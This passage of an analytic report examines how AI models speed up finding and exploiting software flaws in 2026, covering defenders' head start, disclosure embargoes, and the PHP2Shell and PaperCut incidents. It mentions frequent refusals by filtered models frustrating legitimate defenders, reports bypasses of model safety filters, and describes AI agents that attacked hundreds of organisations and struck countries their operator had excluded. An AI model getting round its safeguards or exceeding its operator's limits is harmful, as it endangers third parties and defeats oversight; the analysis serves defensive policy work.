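
### Forecasts with dates

Some forecasts of AI cyber abilities have already proved too slow. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected a rival to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Within a month, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the same 32-step simulated attack as Mythos Preview. The UK's AI minister said in December that officials had not expected any model to solve Zero Energy until 2027. Two cases don't establish a pattern, particularly because models that arrive later than forecast are less likely to be reported.

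In February the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), said AI progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at the same pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. METR's November findings favour dramatic acceleration for now. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

The security researcher who expects defenders to search nearly all code also expects a rough transition in 2026 and 2027, before defence gains the advantage. The researcher reasons that defenders are finding years' worth of old flaws at once, and that each fix leaves anyone who doesn't install it promptly worse off than before, because attackers study patches. Once the old flaws are gone and vendors search new code before release, attackers will have fewer patches to study.

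The first half of this forecast looks sound, but the end date looks early, at least for open-source software, given the size of its backlog.

### Must defenders keep accelerating?

In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank sees no natural end to the race. He assumes that attackers' capability doubles every four months, so a response that is fast enough today would be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two. Defenders who improve only once would fall behind again. In the formula's terms, Blank wants *D* to be no longer than *d*. A 60-day repair time would have to fall to about a week after one year and to less than a day after two. A hospital that has to test every update could not meet that schedule, though some browser developers could.

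However, his multiples exaggerate the benefit of the extra speed. Once an exploit takes only three days, an attacker who becomes eight times faster adds less than three days of exposure to a flaw that takes 60 days to repair, so the length of exposure then depends almost entirely on the repair time.

The opposing view is that the race ends when the flaws run out. Suppose 200 published flaws a year affect a program, and each stays open for 60 days. About 33 are then open at any moment, and faster exploits don't raise that number, even if they are instant. If the vendor finds and fixes 90% of the flaws before release, only about three are open at a time. On this view, defenders don't have to match attackers' speed, even if attackers keep getting faster.

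But Blank's conclusion holds as long as each generation of models uncovers a new layer of flaws, as still seems to be happening in the Linux kernel. If a new layer doubles the number of flaws published each year, the 33 becomes 66 even if attackers and defenders work no faster or slower than before. Smaller programs may run out of flaws much sooner, so some defenders could leave the race years before others.

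Even then, attackers could still get in without a new flaw. The same researcher who expects flaws to run out thinks intrusions by AI agents could remain a serious problem long afterwards. An agent can write a convincing message to everyone in a victim's address book, or keep working through a badly configured network. Small organisations with weak defences used to escape such attention because they weren't worth a skilled attacker's time.

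## How long defenders keep the better model

How soon attackers outpace repair depends partly on when they get the models that speed them up. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders their strongest security models first. The defenders' head start lasts until attackers have an equally capable model. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* measures it as the lead of the strongest models over open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

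### An inequality for the head start

For a flaw that only the better model can find, the head start is long enough if

access lag > time to find + time to fix + time to install

The access lag is the time between defenders getting the model and attackers getting an equally capable one. Install times differ between systems, so the inequality can hold for one owner but not for another.

Suppose the lag is nine months, and defenders take one month to find a flaw and three to fix it. Owners then have five months, or about 152 days, to install the patch. If half of all systems have it after 100 days, as in Lohn and Jackson's model, the share still open when attackers catch up is 2^(−152/100), or about 35%. Other lags give very different results:

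| Access lag | Time left to install | Still open if half install within 100 days | Still open if half install within 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 100% | 100% |
| 7 months | 3 months | 53% | 4% |
| 9 months | 5 months | 35% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 8 months | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| 24 months | 20 months | 1.5% | Under 0.1% |

With a nine-month lag, installing patches five times faster leaves fewer systems open than stretching the lag to two years.

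Cryptographers use a similar inequality to decide when to replace encryption that a large quantum computer could break. Michele Mosca, who proposed it, argued that an organisation is already late if *x* + *y* > *z*. Here *x* is how many years its data must stay secret, *y* is how many years it needs to change its encryption, and *z* is how many years remain until such a computer exists. For example, an organisation that must keep its data secret for ten years and needs eight years to change its encryption is already late if the computer is 15 years away.

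Mosca includes *x* because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The software version has no such term because an intruder can't go back and break into a machine before it was patched. Organisations hope to replace their breakable encryption only once, but a stronger model may find software flaws that the last one missed, and defenders then have to race to patch those too.

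The software inequality is also too optimistic about flaws that already have a patch, because attackers who study the patch may not need the better model. Niv Hoffman and Yair Saban built a system of five AI agents that exploited 174 of 178 publicly known flaws, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. The system used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which anyone could buy, and the flaws had all become public after the models' training data ended. Criminals had already exploited all of them, so they may have been easier to exploit than most. Still, in the nine-month example, attackers who study the patch could start in month four, when it comes out and nobody has installed it.

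### Who got the models first

Anthropic began by restricting access to Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and many had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme in April 2026. In June the company invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and health-care providers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Organisations that joined then had missed eight weeks of the head start.

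*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US think tank IAPS, notes that Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make equipment that controls factories and power grids, appeared to be absent from the original group. Open-source maintainers could apply, but Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the participants and only $4 million in donations for open-source security. IAPS also cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment installed patches monthly or more often. Some of the organisations that needed the longest head start therefore joined late or not at all.

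OpenAI mostly restricted what its models would do for each user. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme that the company began in February. Customers could use GPT-5.3-Codex, but the model refused clearly malicious requests and automatic monitors looked for suspicious activity. People who verified their identity met fewer obstacles. By April, OpenAI was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

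In August OpenAI split access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general model for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of these requests in the Red tier. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2% in the Blue tier. Blue users therefore get almost no extra help with exploits, though their tier is meant for work such as reviewing code and checking patches. According to OpenAI, by November individuals could apply only for Blue, and organisations in Red needed separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

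The public soon had models of similar strength, though with safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April. Two weeks later, its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a version for vetted defenders. Resilient Cyber reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level security tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but filters detect security requests and send them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

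From then on, defenders' head start over anyone who could buy an account depended on those filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a general way around the filters, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Within days the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite the filters. Anthropic has since trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

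Filters also hinder honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders complained of frequent refusals. An attacker can download an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing, so a hospital without special access may get less help from the best model on sale than the attacker gets from a free one several months older.

In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing membership with three levels of access that any qualifying security team can apply for. This reaches many more defenders, but a team that joined in October started six months after the first partners. If attackers are nine months behind those partners, they are only three months behind that team.

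### How far behind are attackers?

IAPS estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. It added seven months to each American model's release date, and so expected China to match Opus 4.6 by September 2026 and Mythos Preview by November or sooner. But this estimate is for general ability, and skill at finding flaws could spread faster or slower. A Chinese laboratory may also have a stronger model than the ones it publishes, so a government could catch up before criminals who rely on published models they can download.

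A longer estimate reportedly comes from an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, which calls for urgent repairs before a "rapidly narrowing window of opportunity" closes. The article's abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, where one reader commented that the article gives defenders 12 to 24 months without explaining where the figure comes from. The reader guessed that it reflects how far open models trail the leading ones, which people put at six to 24 months. The estimate is a weak basis for planning because it has so little support.

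Companies have since suggested shorter times. In August more than 100 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Those three sell AI tools for defence and gain if customers hurry, which is a reason to want better evidence. However, IAPS reached a similar figure without the same commercial interest.

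In the example, about half of all systems are still vulnerable when attackers catch up after seven months, but almost none are if the lag is 24 months. The published estimates therefore don't show whether the head start is long enough.

Copying can shorten the lag. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on its answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek's exchanges concerned logic and alignment, while Moonshot's included coding, which is closer to the skills needed to find flaws.

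TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, reports that by September Anthropic was accusing seven companies, and that three US agencies had named six in a joint warning. China's foreign ministry dismissed these claims as a smear. Two months earlier, Moonshot had denied using distillation. Even if the accusations are true, we can't tell from the number of exchanges how many months the copying saved. Fable 5's filters pass suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, which should make Fable 5's best abilities harder to copy.

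An attacker who stole a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, would immediately have the same model as the defenders and could run it without the company's filters. A stolen customer account is less dangerous because the company can close it, but the risk of account theft is one reason OpenAI requires individuals in its programme to use a physical security key.

### Do small models find the same flaws?

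Some security researchers doubt that the best models have much of a lead. The security company AISLE tested eight models on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. Anthropic had presented the flaw as one of Mythos Preview's main discoveries. Resilient Cyber reports that all eight models detected it when given the relevant code. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small open model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

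AISLE concludes that the advantage lies in the system around the model. It sells such a system, so it benefits if customers believe this. It has also found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 in OpenSSL's January 2026 security release. That record is strong evidence for AISLE's system as a whole, but it doesn't show how well a small open model would do by itself.

The main objection is that AISLE showed the models where to look. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small units into which programmers divide code, and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags 5% of the sound functions would raise about 500 false alarms and one real one. At 1,000 tokens per function, the smallest model could read the whole program for about $1.10. Most of the cost is in working out which alarm is real, and AISLE's test doesn't measure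 that cost because it used code already known to be flawed.

A good system could do much of this sorting, for example by testing each suspected flaw or sending the 501 alarms to a stronger model. But testing requires something that can write a trigger for the flaw, and an attacker who relies on a stronger model still has to get one. AISLE's result shows that recognising some famous flaws takes little ability once somebody has narrowed the search, but not that an attacker could have found them with the same small model.

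In one case, Anthropic has also argued that weaker models could match its own. After the Amazon report, it tested several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic wanted the government to lift its restrictions, so this time it had an interest in showing that its model's lead was small. It later accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding some Kimi users' requests to Claude, so if it tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service, it could have measured Claude instead.

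Searches of whole programs show a larger gap. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's methods may have improved between the two searches, but probably not enough to explain a tenfold rise. Mythos Preview also did better in AISI's 32-step simulated attack, finishing three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 never finished and averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what either model could do against a well-defended company.

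The lag therefore seems to depend on the task. It is close to zero for recognising a flaw in a short piece of code, and for exploiting many flaws that are already public. It is probably several months for searching a large program or carrying out a long attack unaided. The head start helps defenders most with flaws that nobody has reported yet, and least with those that owners have been slow to patch.

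### What compute still limits

An attacker with an equal model must still pay to run it. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its 32-step attack. At Mythos Preview's list price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, an attempt using all of them costs between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix. With three successes in ten attempts, a completed attack would cost about $8,000 to $42,000 on average. An attacker with a smaller budget gets worse results. As IAPS notes, AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%.

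Falling prices weaken this limit. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists token prices of $8 and $40 for a stronger model, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April. Someone running a downloaded model pays for computers instead of tokens, and can rent those by the hour.

A shortage of compute limits how many programs an attacker can search more than it protects any one program. Suppose an attacker had the model and system that OpenAI used on the Linux kernel in October, but only 1% of the budget, or about $12,000. If the search followed Lohn and Jackson's curve with α at 0.4, the attacker would find about 6% as many flaws (0.01^0.6). That is still around 60, and one may be enough for an attack. The smaller budget would matter far more to an attacker who wanted to search a thousand large programs.

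Governments can afford that kind of search. IAPS expects countries with a lot of computing power to train specialised systems and look for flaws in a particular target's software as needed, which would make them less dependent on stockpiled flaws. It recommends keeping US export controls on computing hardware. These controls can lengthen the lag by making strong models harder to train, and they limit how widely a rival can use a model it has copied or stolen, but they do much less against a criminal with a few thousand dollars and one target.

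### The power of whoever is ahead

A long head start helps defenders only if the people who have it use it for defence. In the earlier example of a program with 400 deep flaws, a new model that finds 10% of them gives its holder 40 flaws that nobody else can find during the lag. The holder can report them or keep them for attacks. Keeping them is unusually safe, because others are unlikely to find them until they have an equal model.

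The US government reportedly wants the models for both defence and attack. Anthropic has placed about six engineers at the National Security Agency to adapt Mythos for the agency's operations, according to TechTimes reporting cited by The Next Web. Unnamed sources said these operations could include attacks on networks in China and Iran. If so, people in those countries would benefit from a longer American lead only where the agency or Anthropic's partners reported flaws in software that people there also use.

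Governments can also take access away from defenders. On 12 June, in response to the Amazon report, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A group of US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June, while foreign Glasswing partners waited longer. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The shutdown shortened defenders' head start over attackers who had a different model.

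Giving more defenders access would spread this power, but it would also create more accounts for attackers to steal or misuse. If each organisation had a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one failure that year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. These failures could be brief if the company noticed them and closed the accounts. Restricting access to 50 organisations leaves everyone else waiting for patches and unable to use the best model on their own code.

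When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like this one. Anthropic still decides who qualifies for its October programme.

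## How a flaw becomes visible to everyone at once

Even while defenders have the better model, they can lose their lead on a single flaw on any day, because attackers sometimes learn of it when everyone else does. This can happen in four ways. Someone may publish a patch that reveals the flaw it fixes, or announce the flaw before a patch is out. An embargo may fail because someone else finds the flaw. Or a company may release a model good enough that any user can find the flaw with it.

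| Route | Who knows beforehand | What others learn | Time left for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published patch | The finder, the vendor, sometimes distributors | Which code changed, and how | Until the first exploit, sometimes under an hour |
| Announcement without a patch | The same people | That a serious flaw exists, and in which product | Until someone works out the details |
| Second finder | The same people, then the second finder | Nothing, until the second finder attacks or publishes | Unknown, possibly none |
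| New model | The developer and its early-access partners, if they looked | Nothing about the flaw, but they get the means to find it | Whatever is left of the partners' head start |

### Why a patch helps attackers

Someone who has the patch doesn't need to search a whole large program for the flaw. They can compare the old version with the new one and read only what changed, which may be a few lines. The change often shows what the mistake was. For example, if the new version checks the length of a message before copying it, the old version presumably didn't. The two versions also provide an automatic test, because an input that crashes the old one but not the new one has almost certainly reached the right flaw. Heelan said that work needs a fast and accurate check of this kind before compute can take it over.

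In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues automated part of the process of turning a patch into an attack. Many patches add a check on incoming data, so their tool found the new check and calculated an input that would fail it. That input should trigger the flaw in any unpatched copy of the program. The tool worked on patches for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. They concluded that sending out patches gradually was dangerous, since the first people to receive one could attack those still waiting.

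For years afterwards, most exploits still needed an expert. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, note that WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much of this work the company's models can do alone. They began with 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mozilla publishes its code changes before it ships them to users, and the median gap for these patches was 19 days. Each model received the change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and made three attempts at each patch.

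Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. It turned eight into exploits that ran the attacker's code, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, triggered 11 flaws and exploited two. Opus 4.5, an older model, triggered two and exploited none.

The second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Microsoft keeps the source code private, so the models had to work from the compiled programs. Mythos Preview still triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours. It wrote complete exploits for eight of them, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model completed one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. In a company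 that uses Microsoft's managed update service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of machines, and a forced restart follows only on day 11.

The exploits are not complete attacks. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript component by itself, and breaking out of the full browser takes further steps. The Windows exploits require an account on the machine. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that apply to paying customers and told the models which change was the security fix. In each test, the models failed to produce an exploit for more than half of the patches. But an attacker can choose among a month's patches and needs only one working exploit.

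### Announcements, second finders and new models

An announcement without a patch reveals much less. On 20 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the language used by about 70% of websites, announced an urgent release for the next day. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) reports that the notice gave the severity of two flaws but did not describe them or list the affected versions. Administrators could use the time to find every copy of PHP they ran and arrange for someone to update it.

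Attackers could use the time too. Checking a model's many false alarms is unlikely to be worth the effort when there may be no flaw to find. Once the vendor has announced a critical flaw, an attacker knows there is one, so checking becomes more worthwhile.

Vendors sometimes announce a flaw weeks before they release the patch. PHP did this on 23 October with a less serious flaw that affects only an unusual setup. In its *News Archive* (2026), PHP named a setting that blocks the attack and said the fix would come with the next regular release, which followed on 19 November.

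Sudden, shared exposure of flaws is older than capable AI. In 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library used in thousands of products. A public exploit appeared about two weeks later, and within hours attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable servers. When Heartbleed was discovered a second time, the OpenSSL team decided that two finds of the same flaw at the same time made it riskier to leave unpatched, so it brought the release of the fix forward to that day.

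A second finder who attacks in secret is worse for defenders. Because they don't know about the attacks, they may keep the embargo for weeks after it has stopped protecting anyone.

The release of a new model raises the chance of a second finder for many flaws at once. The rate at which people find a given flaw is roughly the number of searches per day multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Suppose people around the world run 200 searches a day on a program, and the best model on sale finds a certain flaw once in 100,000 searches. Somebody finds it about every 500 days, so the chance of a second finder during a 90-day embargo is 16%. If a new model finds it once in 1,000 searches, somebody finds it about every five days, and the chance of a second finder in the first week alone is 75%. The new rate also applies to embargoes already running, which were agreed when the older model was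 the best available.

Restricted early access is supposed to deal with this. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'* describes one such programme, which pairs security researchers and OpenAI's models with the maintainers of open-source projects. It aims to get as many projects as possible ready before models of this strength go on general sale.

### PHP2Shell

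Two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, prompted PHP's notice of 20 October. Either could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in, and together they affected almost every version of PHP from the previous decade.

PHP's maintainers had seen signs of the underlying problem in 2024 but found no concrete way to attack it. The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, later called the delay "a structural failure", according to Cyprus Mail's *Websites down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026). The team is small for software this widely used. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

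On 30 July 2026 OpenAI invited the security firm Calif into Patch the Planet. According to Calif's timeline in OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026), on 1 August Calif researcher Ryan Austin found several ways to attack PHP. Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August. Three days later it sent a working demonstration, which PHP confirmed the next day. OpenAI's researchers independently found the same cause.

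Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the first flaw by accident on 19 August and reported it on the 24th. A Wiz researcher had asked an AI agent to check whether a weakness in WordPress also worked against Drupal, another system for building websites. According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, the agent reported after eight hours that it had failed, but that it had found a problem in PHP itself. The researcher at first thought the agent had made a mistake.

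Three teams found the problem within 19 days, after maintainers had left it unsolved for two years. The teams weren't entirely independent, since OpenAI and Calif were working in the same programme, and Wiz, which mainly credits Google's Gemini 4 Argon, also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Calif did. But Austin says he used no special model and no tool that others couldn't get. Two further finders in 18 days is one every nine days, a rate that would have produced about seven more in the nine weeks before the patch. Two events are too few to give a reliable rate, but even at a fifth of it, the chance of at least one more finder in that time would have been about 75%.

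The fix took until October because it required major changes to PHP's core, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). About 15 people worked on it and were in touch almost daily for several weeks. Distributors, which package PHP for their own customers, received the fix early so everyone could release it together at 14:00 UTC on 22 October.

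The plan failed in the last two days. The table combines the PHP Foundation's account, reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), with Amazon's observations, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Who learned something |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on a decoy server run by Amazon | At least one attacker already knew |
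| 20 October, 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread online | Everyone, but without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP gives notice and moves the release forward a day | Everyone, officially |
| 20 October, 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake | Anyone who saw a copy |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Further attempts reach Amazon's decoys | Probably several attackers |
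| 21 October, 07:41 | The software company Chainguard publishes fixed builds | Anyone able to compare compiled programs |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patch | Everyone |

A self-employed consultant caused the first leak innocently, by posting the numbers on a forum to warn other PHP users after a contact said there was no embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* adds that the contact had heard this from somebody else. Embargo terms can easily get lost when passed from person to person. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had pointed out in August that many projects handle reports through GitHub's private advisories, which have no field for an embargo date.

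The PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard most sharply, because its release let attackers study the fix more than six hours before most users could install it. Chainguard's chief executive replied that he had consulted several researchers first and had made the fix available to everyone, including non-customers. Attackers had already begun at 02:00, so Chainguard's release can't have prompted them to start. Nobody has explained the attempt on 17 October, which could have come from a leak or from someone else who had found the flaw.

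Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking known forms of the attack about nine hours before the release. It counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Many organisations, including 32 British government services, took their sites down until they could install the patch, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

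### What happened to the unpatched servers

Almost a week after the release, the scanning company Censys detected 11.2 million PHP services with a fixed version and 32.5 million without one. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that about 4.3 million services were updated on each of 22 and 23 October, and that the pace then fell sharply. Lohn and Jackson's install curve predicts that only 4% would be updated in six days, but 26% were, so the alarm probably sped up updating. On 19 November more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched.

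Those counts are rough because another 60 million services didn't reveal their version, and some Linux distributors add a fix without changing the version number, which makes patched servers look vulnerable. Many of the servers that are vulnerable have no official patch. PHP issued fixes only for versions 8.2 and later, while most of the servers Censys saw ran version 7.4, which had its last update four years earlier. The owners of these servers have to move to a newer version, which can break old websites, or find someone who has adapted the fix to the old one.

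Few known break-ins followed. The security companies Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each reported a successful one and then withdrew the claim. By mid-November there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed intrusions, mostly through Palo Alto firewalls that exposed their management pages to the internet, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Some experts quoted in the article think people overestimated the threat.

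The attack was hard to carry out on a real server because operating systems place programs at random positions in memory, a protection the attacker has to get past. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes a researcher who found that most public exploits were unreliable for this reason. The researcher expected them to improve, and VulnCheck soon had one that got past the protection on several versions.

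Later attacks did more damage. From 30 October, attackers used PHP2Shell against Check Point's security gateways and installed backdoors and destructive tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that hackers with suspected links to China broke into a network affiliated with the US government. Intrusions often take months to discover, so the number of known intrusions will probably rise.

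### PaperCut

Attackers were already using two unknown flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program common in schools, when the company warned its customers on 27 August 2026 to restrict access to their servers, so defenders had no embargo period in which to prepare. The company released patches the next day, and a second set a few hours later. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) notes that researchers found ways around the patches, and that 47% of about 2,500 installations tracked by one security firm ran versions too old to have a patch.

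The campaign with hundreds of AI agents started on 31 August, three days after the patches. The attacker had AI compare the patched and unpatched versions, according to Xakep's *Хакер использовал сотни ИИ-агентов для атак на PaperCut* (2026), and tested exploits on a private copy of the software. These steps and the first real break-in took less than four hours. At full speed, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports that, by the security firm GreyNoise's count, the 440 or more compromised systems belonged to 395 organisations.

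The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from DeepSeek, so defenders' early access to the strongest American models did not slow this attacker. Anyone could have done the same with the available patches and tools.

The attacker broke in quickly but took full control of the network in only 12 organisations. In several others, the agents did nothing for days because they were waiting for instructions, according to Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA*. The agents also attacked organisations in countries their operator had told them to avoid.

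PHP2Shell affected vastly more servers and drew millions of exploit attempts, yet PaperCut has many more confirmed victims. The most likely explanation is the type of flaw. The PaperCut flaws let an outsider skip the login and then use the program's own features, so an exploit that worked on one server usually worked on the next. Whether a PHP2Shell exploit worked depended on the exact version of the program and where it sat in memory. PHP's defenders also had filters and a date to prepare for, but that can't explain the whole difference, because so many servers were unpatched.

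### How long should a flaw stay secret?

Fast rediscovery is usually an argument for shorter deadlines. If another finder appears every nine days, about three will appear during a 30-day embargo and ten during a 90-day one, and any of them may be a criminal. A deadline also pushes vendors to offer partial protection early, such as a safer setting or a traffic filter. Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay* reports that Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, argues coordination has to speed up because the time between a patch and a working exploit keeps shrinking. But a 30-day deadline counted from Calif's report would have expired on 10 September, when PHP was probably still far from a complete fix. Publication then would have exposed tens of millions of servers with no patch to install.

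Silent fixes avoid the deadline. The vendor ships the repair at once among hundreds of ordinary changes and doesn't mention the flaw. Nobody has to keep a secret for weeks, and automatic updates protect users before they know about the danger. This works best when the code is closed and updates are automatic. For other software, owners who see no warning have little reason to update quickly. Attackers can also have a model read every change to look for the fix. If reading each change cost a dollar, an invented price, screening 1,000 changes would cost half as much as one Windows exploit did in Anthropic's study. Xiao and colleagues' models didn't have to pick out security fixes from ordinary changes, so their results don't show how well this would work.

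Supporters of simultaneous releases accept that a patch reveals the flaw, so they try to ensure that everyone can install it at that moment. Brumley and colleagues suggested in 2008 that vendors send out encrypted patches and publish the key later, so that every machine could have the patch on its disk before anyone could read it. This is more valuable when exploits can be written quickly, since a six-hour gap between two distributors hardly mattered when exploits took weeks. PHP tried a simpler version by trusting its distributors with the readable fix, and one of them released it early. Encryption would require trusting fewer people, but it would not help servers that no longer receive updates.

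The argument for longer secrecy is that a few secret attackers do less harm than the many who follow publication. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure deadlines open by default, on the grounds that AI would find more complex flaws that take longer to fix. Suppose publishing today, without a patch, would cause 100 units of damage, while publishing in 60 days with a patch would cause 40. Waiting is worthwhile if secret attackers do an average of less than 1 unit of damage a day in the meantime. Quick rediscovery alone doesn't justify publishing sooner, because the second finder might be a security company such as Wiz rather than an attacker. Once the patch is ready, though, waiting longer prevents little further damage, so little reason remains for secrecy.

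After PHP2Shell, OpenAI proposed a disclosure process with no fixed period of secrecy. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), maintainers would first confirm the flaw and build a fix, then give early notice to organisations that protect many others, followed by governments and a wider circle, before the release. They would reconsider the release date if the flaw leaked, a public patch revealed it, repairs stalled or attacks began. OpenAI is still asking how long the secrecy should last and how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks.

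The plan to speed up once attacks begin works only if somebody notices them. Amazon's decoy recorded the 17 October attempt, but analysts recognised it only on the 21st, when they went back through old records. To catch such an attempt in time, decoy operators would need to know what the attack looks like while the flaw is still secret, so more people could leak it.

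## Whether total risk rises smoothly or jumps

A single system becomes breakable suddenly, on the day an attacker has a working exploit for it. Total risk across all systems can still rise smoothly if those days are spread out.

Suppose 10,000 systems each go from safe to unsafe in a day when they pass their crossing points, on unrelated dates spread evenly over five years. About 167 become unsafe in a typical month, and the monthly number rarely falls outside 140 to 195, so a chart of the running total looks almost like a straight line. If 3,000 of the systems share a component, they may all become unsafe on the same day, which would put a large step in the line.

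### What correlation does to the total

Let N be the number of systems, *p* the chance that attackers compromise each one in a year, and ρ the correlation between any two of them. ρ is 0 if one system's fate gives no information about another's, and 1 if the two always fall together. The average number of compromised systems is N*p* whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the yearly totals scatter around that average, is

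N*p*(1−*p*)[1+(N−1)ρ]

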